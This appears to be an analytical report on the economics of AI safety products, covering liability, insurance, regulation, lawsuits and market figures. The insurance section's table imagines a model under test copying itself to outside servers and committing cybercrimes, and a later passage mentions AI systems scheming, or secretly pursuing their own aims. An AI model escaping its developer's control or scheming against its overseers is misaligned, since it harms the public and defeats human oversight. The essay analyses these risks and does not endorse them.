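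These results are theoretical, and the numbers in the examples are illustrative, not estimates from a real market. The model gives sellers a sound reason to expect demand for protection against everyday failures if deployers pay for the accidents. But Tsoy assumes that they do, and the worked example at the start shows how much depends on that assumption.

### How a weak rule can raise demand and lower safety

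In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment, but a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak standard can make AI less safe if it applies only to deployers.

The simplest model has one developer and one deployer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the deployer can raise it further. Each company's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes.

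Laufer and colleagues give an example that sets all costs and revenues to 1. Without regulation, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and if the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Then a regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49. The developer can now contribute nothing, because it knows the deployer must meet the standard to stay in business. Its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The deployer does all the safety work, keeps almost no profit and stops at 0.49, so the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

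The drop in this example is very small, but the formulas from Laufer and colleagues imply that, with a fixed equal split of revenue, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. At the bottom of that range, safety falls by almost a quarter. They also prove that some weak standard will backfire in this model under any split that gives both companies a share.

In the example, the deployer's safety work nearly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49. A firm selling tools to deployers would see its market grow and might well conclude that the rule was working. Rising sales are poor evidence that AI is becoming safer unless the firm also knows what safety work the developer has stopped doing.

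A standard that binds both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not rely on a private promise instead, because once the developer had invested, the deployer would earn more by doing less than it had agreed.

Tsoy attributes the different results to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of bargaining and investment probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues fix the developer's share of the revenue before it invests, so it keeps that share even if it leaves the work to the deployer. In Tsoy's model, the two bargain after the developer has invested, and a developer that has done less gets a lower fee. Real contracts presumably include both arrangements, and neither paper tests its predictions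 against data.

### The comparison with cybersecurity

Supporters of AI safety companies often point to cybersecurity, where firms make good money preventing harm. Tsoy notes that the formula for accident costs is mathematically identical to one that the economists Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for the risk of a security breach. A company deciding how much to spend on either kind of protection faces much the same calculation, so whether the comparison holds depends on who bears the loss.

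When attackers steal a company's money or disable its computers, the company suffers most of the damage, so it wants protection even if no law requires it. When they steal its customers' records, the customers suffer much of the harm. AI failures vary in the same way. A deployer whose agent deletes its database bears nearly the whole loss, but the victim of a fake intimate image may have no connection to the deployer whose AI made it. The success of cybersecurity firms is therefore good evidence that deployers will pay to protect themselves, but much weaker evidence that they will pay to protect others.

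Deployers can suffer large losses themselves. On 29 October 2026, attackers moved about $6.34 billion out of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance traced part of the attack to a fake job interview in September, after which one of its engineers downloaded a coding assignment containing malicious software. The attackers then used the engineer's computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's digital wallets. On one of these devices, they found a credential that let them install software on Binance's systems.

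Binance said it would absorb the loss itself. By early November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or blocked, although Binance was still checking that figure. Brooks (2026), in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*, reports that Binance has since reimbursed its users. If Binance had put the chance of such a theft at one in a hundred each year, its expected loss would have been about $63 million a year. A tool that cut the risk by a fifth would then have been worth almost $13 million a year, which is more than most safety products would cost.

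Yet Binance already had every reason to protect itself, and its defences failed to detect the malicious software. A company that bears the whole loss will want protection, but it may misjudge the risk, buy something that doesn't work, or build its own protection. After the theft, Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools and said it would invite independent security experts to review the incident, so outside firms may get some of the work. Hijacking the AI tools was only one step in a long attack, so a product that protected only those tools might not have stopped it.

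Customers reacted rather mildly. After Binance reopened withdrawals, they took out $3.6 billion more than they put in, which Claims Journal's *Binance Details $3.6 Billion in Net Outflows After Cyber Theft* (2026) called a relatively soft blow. The promise to repay everyone probably helped. Still, if customers stay after a theft this large, the fear of losing them may be a weaker reason to buy safety products than the direct loss of money.

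Even here, some of the harm fell on outsiders. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft, and Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports repeated warnings from American agencies that stolen digital assets help pay for the country's weapons programmes. Binance had no financial reason to consider that danger when it decided how much to spend on security.

### What people say they will pay

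Few experiments have measured what anyone will pay for safer AI. The most relevant ones involve consumers and mostly concern privacy, so they provide little evidence about what a bank or a hospital would pay to prevent accidents, and none about extreme risk.

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), researchers asked people to choose between AI assistant plans with randomly varied prices and privacy features. The users most concerned about privacy valued keeping human reviewers away from their conversations at more than $15 a month, and keeping the conversations out of training at nearly $7. But price was the main reason for 38% of all choices. The researchers concluded that privacy can set a plan apart but cannot make up for a high price.

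People may pay a fair price for safety when they would bear the loss themselves. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment where participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to optimal under economic theory, and people who chose to use the personalised service overbid. This is encouraging for sellers, but the label removed the risk completely. The researchers warn that many real labels could not send such a strong signal, and a safety product that only lowers a risk is harder to value.

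Trust may bring in more customers without making each one pay more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents that took over everyday tasks. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but among the people willing to pay, trust made no significant difference to the amount. If the same is true of businesses, a deployer might buy safety products to win hesitant customers, but it could not expect to recover the cost through higher prices. But the study measured trust that people already had and did not test whether a safety product would increase it.

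Buyers can also pay more for help that is no better. *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants estimated how much of a news article AI had written, and could pay for help from an AI detector or from other people. They offered more for the detector, although it helped no more than people did, and helped less when the articles came from the more advanced of two models. They also offered no more for help when the task was harder. The detector would have passed the test of premise 3 because people were willing to pay for it, even though they would have done at least as well with the cheaper human help.

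## Demand created by law, liability and insurance

A company that would lose little from an accident may still pay to prevent it if the law requires a safeguard, if a court would make the company compensate the victims, or if an insurer won't cover the company without the safeguard. Fines, damages and premiums add to the buyer's share of the loss. In the earlier example, that share determined whether the deployer bought a tool. They also make the seller dependent on lawmakers, judges and underwriters, who can change their minds.

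### Rules that require a safeguard

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. These companies must manage each system's risks, document how it works, provide for human oversight and show through a conformity assessment that they have met the rules. For most stand-alone systems, the company may do the assessment itself. The law requires independent assessors mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. The compulsory market for audits is therefore much smaller than the market for help with compliance.

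In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Lawmakers explained that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national authorities that would oversee the rules had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

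Demand had weakened before the delay became law. In January, *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the proposal alone was slowing companies' spending on compliance and unsettling the young profession of AI governance. European banks, which are among the likely customers, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026).

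BSI, a testing and certification group, had already begun to invest in staff and procedures for assessing AI. In its response to the proposal, BSI (2026) warned that prolonged uncertainty would discourage such investment and leave fewer assessors ready when the rules applied. It objected to a plan to delay the duties until the standards were ready, and asked for fixed dates. The final law sets them, so sellers know how long they have to wait, unless lawmakers postpone the duties again.

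Waiting is harder for a young company than for BSI, which has plenty of other certification work. Suppose a startup hired auditors to be ready for August 2026 and spends $300,000 a month. A 16-month delay would cost it another $4.8 million before the law brings in any customers, and investors may hesitate to fund the wait when the date has already moved once.

Some of the postponed demand may never arrive. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling that model without further certification until it significantly changes the design. Companies can therefore avoid an assessment by launching early, though AI systems change so often that many will probably lose the exemption before long. Lawmakers also weakened a duty already in force. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now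 they only have to support such learning, so sellers of training have a weaker legal requirement to cite.

Sellers have had to find other arguments. SGS (2026), another testing company, told customers to act at once and offered to assess their readiness, though it has an obvious interest in giving that advice. Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that corporate customers will keep up the pressure, because a software company has to answer a large customer's questions about its AI when a contract comes up for renewal, whatever the date in the law. This is plausible for a bank that would ask anyway because it fears a costly failure, but a customer that asks only because of the coming legal requirement can also postpone its questions.

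The amendment also created some new demand. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. The ban covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and its provider has not taken adequate measures to stop them. Lawmakers give prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection as examples of such measures, and firms already sell products like these. Lawmakers consider measures adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A firm that builds a better filter may therefore raise the legal minimum for the whole industry and increase demand for its own product. Without the ban, the image generator's provider would have little financial reason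 to buy a filter, because the harm falls on the victims.

### What companies changed after lawsuits and investigations

A court can make a company pay for harm that no specific rule forbids, and the company may change its behaviour long before a verdict. Three developers changed their products around the time of lawsuits or investigations.

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Character.AI announced new protections for minors at the same time. In December two families in Texas sued, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. In October 2025 it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed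 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. On the same day OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it was planning parental controls. It released them at the end of September, and in January 2026 it began rolling out software that estimates whether a user is under 18.

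That same month, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of real people on the social network X. X first restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. X then said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from Grok afterwards.

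The order of events does not prove that legal pressure caused the changes. Character.AI must have been working on its first set of protections before Garcia sued, though it may have expected the lawsuit. By October 2025 it also faced an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. X limited Grok's images to subscribers after the press and several governments had begun complaining, but before either investigation had formally begun.

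The companies made most of these changes themselves. But Character.AI said it would combine its own age checks with outside tools, including those of the identity-verification company Persona, and OpenAI uses Persona to let adults correct a wrong estimate of their age. Legal pressure may have helped Persona find customers, although its product checks who is using the chatbot and doesn't improve the chatbot's answers.

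### Losses too large to pay

A court can award victims only what the company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed judgment-proof injurers, who cannot fully pay for the harm they are liable for. They take too little care because they will not bear the whole loss.

The developer in the earlier example, worth $1 billion and with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, gains little by making the accident less likely. It gains nothing from an emergency shutdown system that would halve the damage, because a $50 billion loss would also bankrupt it. If that system and a product that would halve the chance of the accident each cost $5 million a year, the developer would buy neither, although either would prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year.

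A company close to bankruptcy may have a reason to spend more on care, because any money it saved would go to the victims if an accident happened. Trout points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that this matters little when an accident is very unlikely.

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. Trout tests this with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it. On 2025 figures, Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask their investors for the money. Trout concludes that other problems distort the leading developers' decisions more than being judgment-proof does. But the $20 billion figure is not based on how much damage AI could do.

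### How premiums could reward safety

An insurer charges every year for the risk of an accident, and it can charge less to customers who take more care. Suppose a law made the developer in the example buy $20 billion of cover. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be a thousandth of that, or $20 million a year. If the insurer halved the premium for a customer that halved the chance of an accident, the $5 million product would cut the developer's premium by $10 million a year, so the developer would buy it. The shutdown system would still have no buyer, because the insurer would owe $20 billion whether the damage was $50 billion or $100 billion.

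Without a law, the developer would not buy this much cover, because it would be insuring losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims. The insurer must also be able to tell whether its customer is taking care. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them when insurers cannot. A customer that pays the same premium however it behaves has less reason to be careful than one with its own money at stake, which economists call moral hazard.

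Some companies might buy insurance without any law. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about what might go wrong is a major reason why businesses hold back from using AI. They see insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks as ways of reducing that uncertainty, and express its cost as:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

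Here E(X) is the average return a company expects from an AI project, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes variation. If a project has an expected return of $10 million, a σ of $8 million and a λ of 0.5, it is worth $6 million to the company. If insurance and testing reduce σ to $4 million, the project is worth $8 million, so the company would pay up to $2 million for them even if the average return stayed the same. But E(X) counts only the company's own returns, so the formula leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody makes the company pay for it. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

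Evidence from other industries suggests that insurance premiums can change behaviour. When insurers raised premiums on commercial property in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners fitted new roofs to get better terms. Cyber insurers charge less for good security and refuse some customers whose security is poor.

AI is harder to insure because many customers depend on the same few models. An insurer might cover 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It would pay out $10 million in an average year. If the deployers' failures were independent, it would almost never pay more than $20 million in a year. If they all used one model and it failed for everyone at once, the average would still be $10 million, but the insurer would owe $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. Tomei and colleagues add that insurers struggle to assess opaque systems, and that nobody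 yet knows how courts will divide the blame for many AI failures.

### What insurers cover now

The AI Underwriting Company, which Ralston's fund has backed, sells a certificate together with insurance. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, as Konrad reported in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early product hire at Anthropic. The company certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Konrad likens the certificate to a SOC 2 report, which business customers often ask for and in which an auditor assesses a software company's controls. The insurance covers losses an agent causes, for example by leaking data or giving a customer false information.

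Selling both gives the company a reason to test properly, provided it bears some of the cost when a certified agent fails. Founders of AI startups gave Konrad reactions ranging from optimism to the complaint that this was a "new racket" they would have to pay for.

Demand for specialist cover depends partly on what ordinary business policies pay for. Few of them mention AI. Trout reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as false statements and copyright violations. A deployer with such a policy has little reason to buy specialist cover, or to prove that its agent is safe in order to get it. But insurers are adding more exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. If insurers adopt them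 widely, deployers will lose cover they may not have known they had, and specialist insurers will gain customers.

Insurers offer very little cover for catastrophes. Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they limit what the insurer pays on any one claim.

### Where insurers would make AI safer

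Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which did not fund the paper. Trout mainly examines when insurance reduces harm overall, given that it also tempts customers to be careless. Insurers can set conditions, inspect customers, pay for safety research and refuse claims after gross negligence. These measures must prevent more harm than the carelessness causes, and they can achieve little if something else already makes companies careful. Trout therefore divides accidents by size and by victim, leaving out deliberate attacks and misuse, which an attacker cannot insure against.

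| Type of accident | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows bad advice from a model. Insurers can add little. | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work. Insurers can add little. |
| Rare, costing over $100 million | A coding agent's mistake shuts down a major platform. Insurers can add something. | A model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits serious cybercrimes. Insurers can add most. |

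Customers can stop buying a product they learn is dangerous, so the seller has some reason to prevent product accidents even without insurance, but outsiders have no such power over the company. Managers also tend to neglect rare disasters, because people tend to treat a very small chance as zero and because the manager will probably have changed jobs before anything happens. Insurers have more practice with such risks, and European regulators require them to hold enough capital to survive all but about one year in 200.

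AI developers have further reasons to do too little about catastrophes. They are racing for market share, their rivals benefit from any safety research they publish, and a disaster at one company could ruin all their reputations. An insurer that covered several developers could pay for research that helped all its customers, and would gain from every accident it prevented. American car insurers did something similar by jointly funding an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

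Some insurers have underpriced risks to win business, and others have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, that would cover a few major developers for catastrophes only. This is unlikely unless a law requires the insurance. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because the developer would still be carrying its own risk.

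The argument gives reason to doubt that selling insurance will make AI much safer. An agent's everyday mistakes are the easiest risks to price and insure today, but they are mostly the kind where Trout expects insurers to improve care least. Insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophes, but there is hardly any voluntary demand for that cover. Even compulsory cover would stop at about $20 billion, and no one can insure against human extinction, although measures against smaller catastrophes might also make extinction less likely.

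### When a government penalises a safety limit

Governments can also make safety more expensive. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

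The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the court considered that designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. The firm also says the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a danger in itself.

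On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

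The Pentagon can hold this position without being hostile to safety, because an army that depends on a model has good reason to worry if the supplier can decide in the middle of an operation what the model may do. But a developer also needs some control over a model after delivery to correct dangerous faults. A firm that sells remotely updated safeguards might face the same objection.

Under the earlier formula, a company adopts a safety measure only if *B* > *C* + *R*. The designation increases *R*, the business the company would lose to rivals that skip the measure. Anthropic could lose more than its own contract, because other companies must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon. The technology trade association CCIA says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and adds to contractors'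 uncertainty. A contractor may now prefer a model whose developer sets fewer conditions, even if the contractor has no wish to build autonomous weapons or conduct surveillance.

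## What is spent on AI safety products and what investors have earned

Published figures on the market for AI safety products mix four things: forecasts of what customers will spend, revenue from what they have already paid, money investors have put into the sellers, and money those investors have got back, usually when a larger company buys the seller. None is a reliable guide to the others, because a startup can raise $100 million with little revenue, and a firm with steady customers can still sell for less than its investors put in.

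### Forecasts and what they count

In August the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on securing AI would reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, 68.7% more than in 2026, and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Gartner names four kinds of product.

| Product | What it does | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Protects AI applications against attacks such as prompt injection | 508 | 851 |
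| AI usage control | Limits which AI tools staff use and what data they share with them | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | Keep track of a company's AI systems and the rules for using them | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | Check and direct the traffic between applications and models | 251 | 429 |
| Other | | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | | 2,835 | 4,783 |

Almost half of the money falls under "other", so nobody can tell from these figures how much customers spend on, say, evaluations.

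Forecasts for 2030 differ. In July the Software Strategies Blog (2026), which follows Gartner's data every quarter, reported that annual spending on securing AI would be $21.9 billion higher in 2030 than in 2025, the largest increase of any security category. Gartner's August figures imply spending of about $1.5 billion in 2025, so the 2030 total would be more than $23 billion. But another post on the same blog gives Gartner's 2030 forecast as $16.4 billion. The two numbers may come from different quarterly updates or use different definitions.

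How a spending estimate defines the market can affect the figure far more than when the estimate was made. In May, Gartner (2026) put spending on "AI cybersecurity" at $51.3 billion for 2026, 18 times its figure for securing AI. Most of the difference seems to come from ordinary security products with AI built in, such as a firewall that uses AI to spot intruders. Such a firewall may protect a company well, but it doesn't make an AI system safer. Gartner calls this category AI-amplified security, and the Software Strategies Blog describes it as existing budgets moving to new versions of familiar products.

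News about startups can mislead in the same way. Investors valued Armadin at more than $2.5 billion in a funding round. Business Standard's *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn after new funding* (2026) links the round to a rush of money into defences against AI-driven cyberattacks. These defences protect against criminals who use AI, but a bank that wants to stop its own chatbot leaking customers' records needs a different product.

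The largest forecast uses the widest definition of the market. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, cite a forecast by Juniper Ventures that the world market for "AI assurance technology" will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. This includes alignment techniques, secure hardware, auditing tools, risk management software, and tools for marking AI-generated content. The forecast is 17 times Gartner's forecast of $16.4 billion for 2030. To reach it, the market would have to more than double every year, and Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways say that these technologies do not yet exist at scale.

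Totals for money invested can vary just as much, depending on which companies are counted. Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety and research company and has raised tens of billions of dollars. Readers can learn almost nothing about firms that sell safety products from a total that includes it.

### What sellers receive

Revenue figures are harder to find than forecasts because most sellers are private companies or small parts of large ones. The British government has made the most detailed attempt to count them. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by its technology department, DSIT, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is sales minus what firms pay other firms for goods and services.

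Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in assurance, and they accounted for £0.36 billion of the total. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 firms with a wider range of products, and 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. Even so, the number of specialists had risen from 17 in a government study published in 2023.

The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) has newer figures for a narrower market, security for AI systems. It identified 111 firms that sell this in the UK, up from 66 a year earlier. Of these, 32 are specialists, with 417 staff and combined revenue of £69.4 million, one of the few figures for what specialist sellers actually receive. Their revenue averages about £2.2 million per firm and totals less than half a per cent of the £14.7 billion that the UK's whole cybersecurity industry earns. The market is larger than this, because the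 other 79 firms also sell security for AI, but the analysis could not separate that income from the rest of their sales. It describes its estimates as indicative.

The UK government's projections for the AI assurance market have grown faster than the evidence for them. In 2024 DSIT thought the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about its recent rate. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) followed ten months later, and ISMS.online's *Can the UK Create a Multibillion Pound AI Assurance Sector* reports that the government now believes the market could reach nearly £19 billion by 2035 with the right backing. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow about 18% a year to reach the earlier projection and about 31% a year to reach the later one. A founder who quotes either projection to investors is mostly quoting an assumption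 about growth.

Firms sometimes publish their growth rate but not their revenue. HiddenLayer (2026), a Texan company that protects AI models and agents from attack, says its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) grew more than tenfold in a year. That would put it a little over $5 million if it started at $500,000, or over $50 million if it started at $5 million. HiddenLayer also says it signed more than 50 new customers, including banks, insurers, airlines and American defence and intelligence agencies. The customer list is better evidence of demand than the growth rate, because large organisations in several industries have evidently decided to pay.

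### The 5 to 10% estimate

Hobbhahn suggests in *The case for AGI safety products* that AI safety could become a huge market, comparing it to IT security, which is "about 5-10% of the size of the IT market". Ho made a similar guess for risk and compliance.

The benchmark looks too high. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide IT spending of $6.37 trillion in 2026. The Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner expects information security spending of $247.5 billion in the same year, or 3.9% of the IT total. Gartner's (2025) older forecast of $240 billion gives almost the same share. The IT total includes the huge data centres that technology companies are building for AI, so security may well take a larger share of an ordinary company's IT budget.

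Spending on AI safety products is much further from the benchmark, unless the comparison is a very narrow one.

| Comparison for 2026, from Gartner's forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Information security as a share of all IT spending | 3.9% |
| Securing AI as a share of all AI spending | 0.11% |
| Securing AI as a share of AI spending without infrastructure | 0.24% |
| "AI cybersecurity" as a share of all AI spending | 2.0% |
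| Securing AI compared with spending on AI models alone | 8.7% |

Of every $100 that companies spend on AI, about 11 cents goes to securing it. To raise that share to 5%, they would have to spend $130 billion on AI security in 2026, 46 times the forecast.

A like-for-like comparison has to include AI hardware, because IT spending includes hardware too. Measured against spending on models alone, the market is already within Hobbhahn's range, and a supporter could argue that this is the fairer comparison because chips don't need guardrails. But many companies also get AI as a feature of other software, which needs protecting but probably doesn't count as spending on models.

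Gartner expects spending on securing AI to grow by 69% in 2027 and all AI spending by 35%, which would raise the share spent on securing AI. If both kept growing at those rates, that share would reach 5% in about 17 years, but neither rate is likely to last that long. Hobbhahn was writing about a future in which AI does much of the economy's work and its human overseers need tools to keep it safe, so present figures cannot disprove his estimate. But an investor who relies on it is betting on a large change in what customers buy.

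Gartner's figure probably leaves out a good deal of the safety work that developers do in-house. A developer that pays its own staff to red-team a model spends money on safety, but no seller earns anything from it. Total spending on AI safety could therefore be much closer to Hobbhahn's range than the market for safety products is.

### What customers buy

Customers mostly pay for protection against attacks and data leaks. Among the 111 British sellers, 57% advertise security for models, 43% offer advice, 41% protect AI systems while they run, and 21% sell red-teaming or similar tests. Only 5% advertise control over what agents can access, although the researchers expect this to grow quickly.

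Those figures cover the services that firms offer, some of which may have few buyers. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 250 security firms, 50 of them sellers of AI security, about why their clients buy. A large majority said that clients wanted protection against breaches, disrupted services or attacks through their suppliers. Over half mentioned regulation, and just under half mentioned contracts. This fits the earlier argument that companies buy protection mainly against losses they would bear themselves, and that the law is a secondary reason.

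About half of the firms said that uninterested clients thought their existing security was good enough or underestimated the danger of a breach. Sellers have an interest in saying this, and it is hard to tell such clients from those that have weighed the risk and accepted it. But 51% of the AI security firms also said that new legislation would encourage them to expand what they offer, and 70% said the same of more demand from clients, which suggests that they are not turning customers away.

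DSIT's 2024 study found that most buyers of AI assurance wanted to protect their reputation. Demand was strongest in industries that already do extensive testing and documentation, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. When DSIT surveyed British business leaders, 94% knew of performance testing but only 35% knew of red-teaming. Sellers of red-teaming may therefore first have to explain what it is.

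Hobbhahn makes the same distinction between what sells and what doesn't. He says there is large-scale demand for stopping leaks and jailbreaks, and contrasts this with making sure that an AI system inside a developer does not scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims. Neither Gartner nor the British government lists testing for scheming as a category. Gartner's "other" category may include some of this work, but the natural customers for it are the few companies that build the most advanced models.

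### What investors have put in

Investors have been more enthusiastic than customers. The table lists some of the funding rounds and purchases of 2025 and 2026.

| Firm | What it sells | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Interpretability | Funding round, 2026 | $150 million |
| Alice | Red-teaming and guardrails | Funding round, 2026 | $140 million |
| Zenity | Security and governance for agents | Funding round, August 2026 | $125 million |
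| HiddenLayer | Attack simulation and protection for models and agents | Funding round, September 2026 | $100 million |
| Opaque | Hardware protection for data that AI systems use | Funding round, February 2026 | $24 million |
| AI Underwriting Company | Certificates and insurance for agents | Launch, July 2025 | $15 million |
| Fiddler AI | Testing and monitoring of agents | CrowdStrike agreed to buy it, November 2026 | About $396 million |
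| LayerX | Control over how staff use AI | Akamai agreed to buy it, May 2026 | About $205 million |
| Dreadnode | Simulated attacks on agents | CrowdStrike agreed to buy it, November 2026 | About $99 million |
| Virtue AI | Testing and protection for AI systems | Fortinet bought it, August 2026 | – |
| Opaque | As above | Anthropic bought it, October 2026 | – |

The four largest rounds come to $515 million, equal to 18% of what Gartner expects customers to spend on securing AI in 2026. Zenity (2026) says it will use its money to expand abroad and meet demand from large companies. SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* puts HiddenLayer's total funding at over $155 million. Rounds this large suggest that investors expect the market to become many times larger, but they have earned nothing from these investments yet.

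### What investors have got back

So far investors have got money back mainly by selling firms to larger companies. CrowdStrike, a large security company, is acquiring Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million, of which Fiddler reportedly accounts for about four-fifths (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). It plans to build Dreadnode's technology into a product it already sells. Akamai's purchase of LayerX is one of several deals in which established companies brought AI expertise in-house (Palmer, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*). Fortinet's purchase of Virtue AI is similar (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*). In 2025, Check Point bought Lakera, the maker of Lakera Guard, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI. AI developers buy such firms too, as OpenAI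 did with Promptfoo, which makes testing tools.

These buyers are paying for expected growth. Akamai's price for LayerX is nearly half of Gartner's forecast for total spending on AI usage control in 2026. If the growth doesn't come, Akamai will bear the loss, because LayerX's investors will already have their money.

Gartner expects larger security companies to keep buying startups and to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, where they can add AI features to systems their customers already have. A startup in those areas may end up competing with its best customer. The Software Strategies Blog gives the example of security for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Runlayer raised $11 million for this in November 2025, and Helmet Security raised $9 million in December. By March 2026, Cisco had added controls for the protocol to an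 existing product.

Whether a seller rewards its investors, as premise 4 requires, therefore depends heavily on selling the company at the right moment. In February, for example, Opaque announced that it had raised $24 million, which brought its total funding to $55.5 million and valued the company at about $300 million, including the new money (OPAQUE, 2026). Investors in that round bought about 8% of the company. Eight months later Anthropic bought Opaque, according to *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026).

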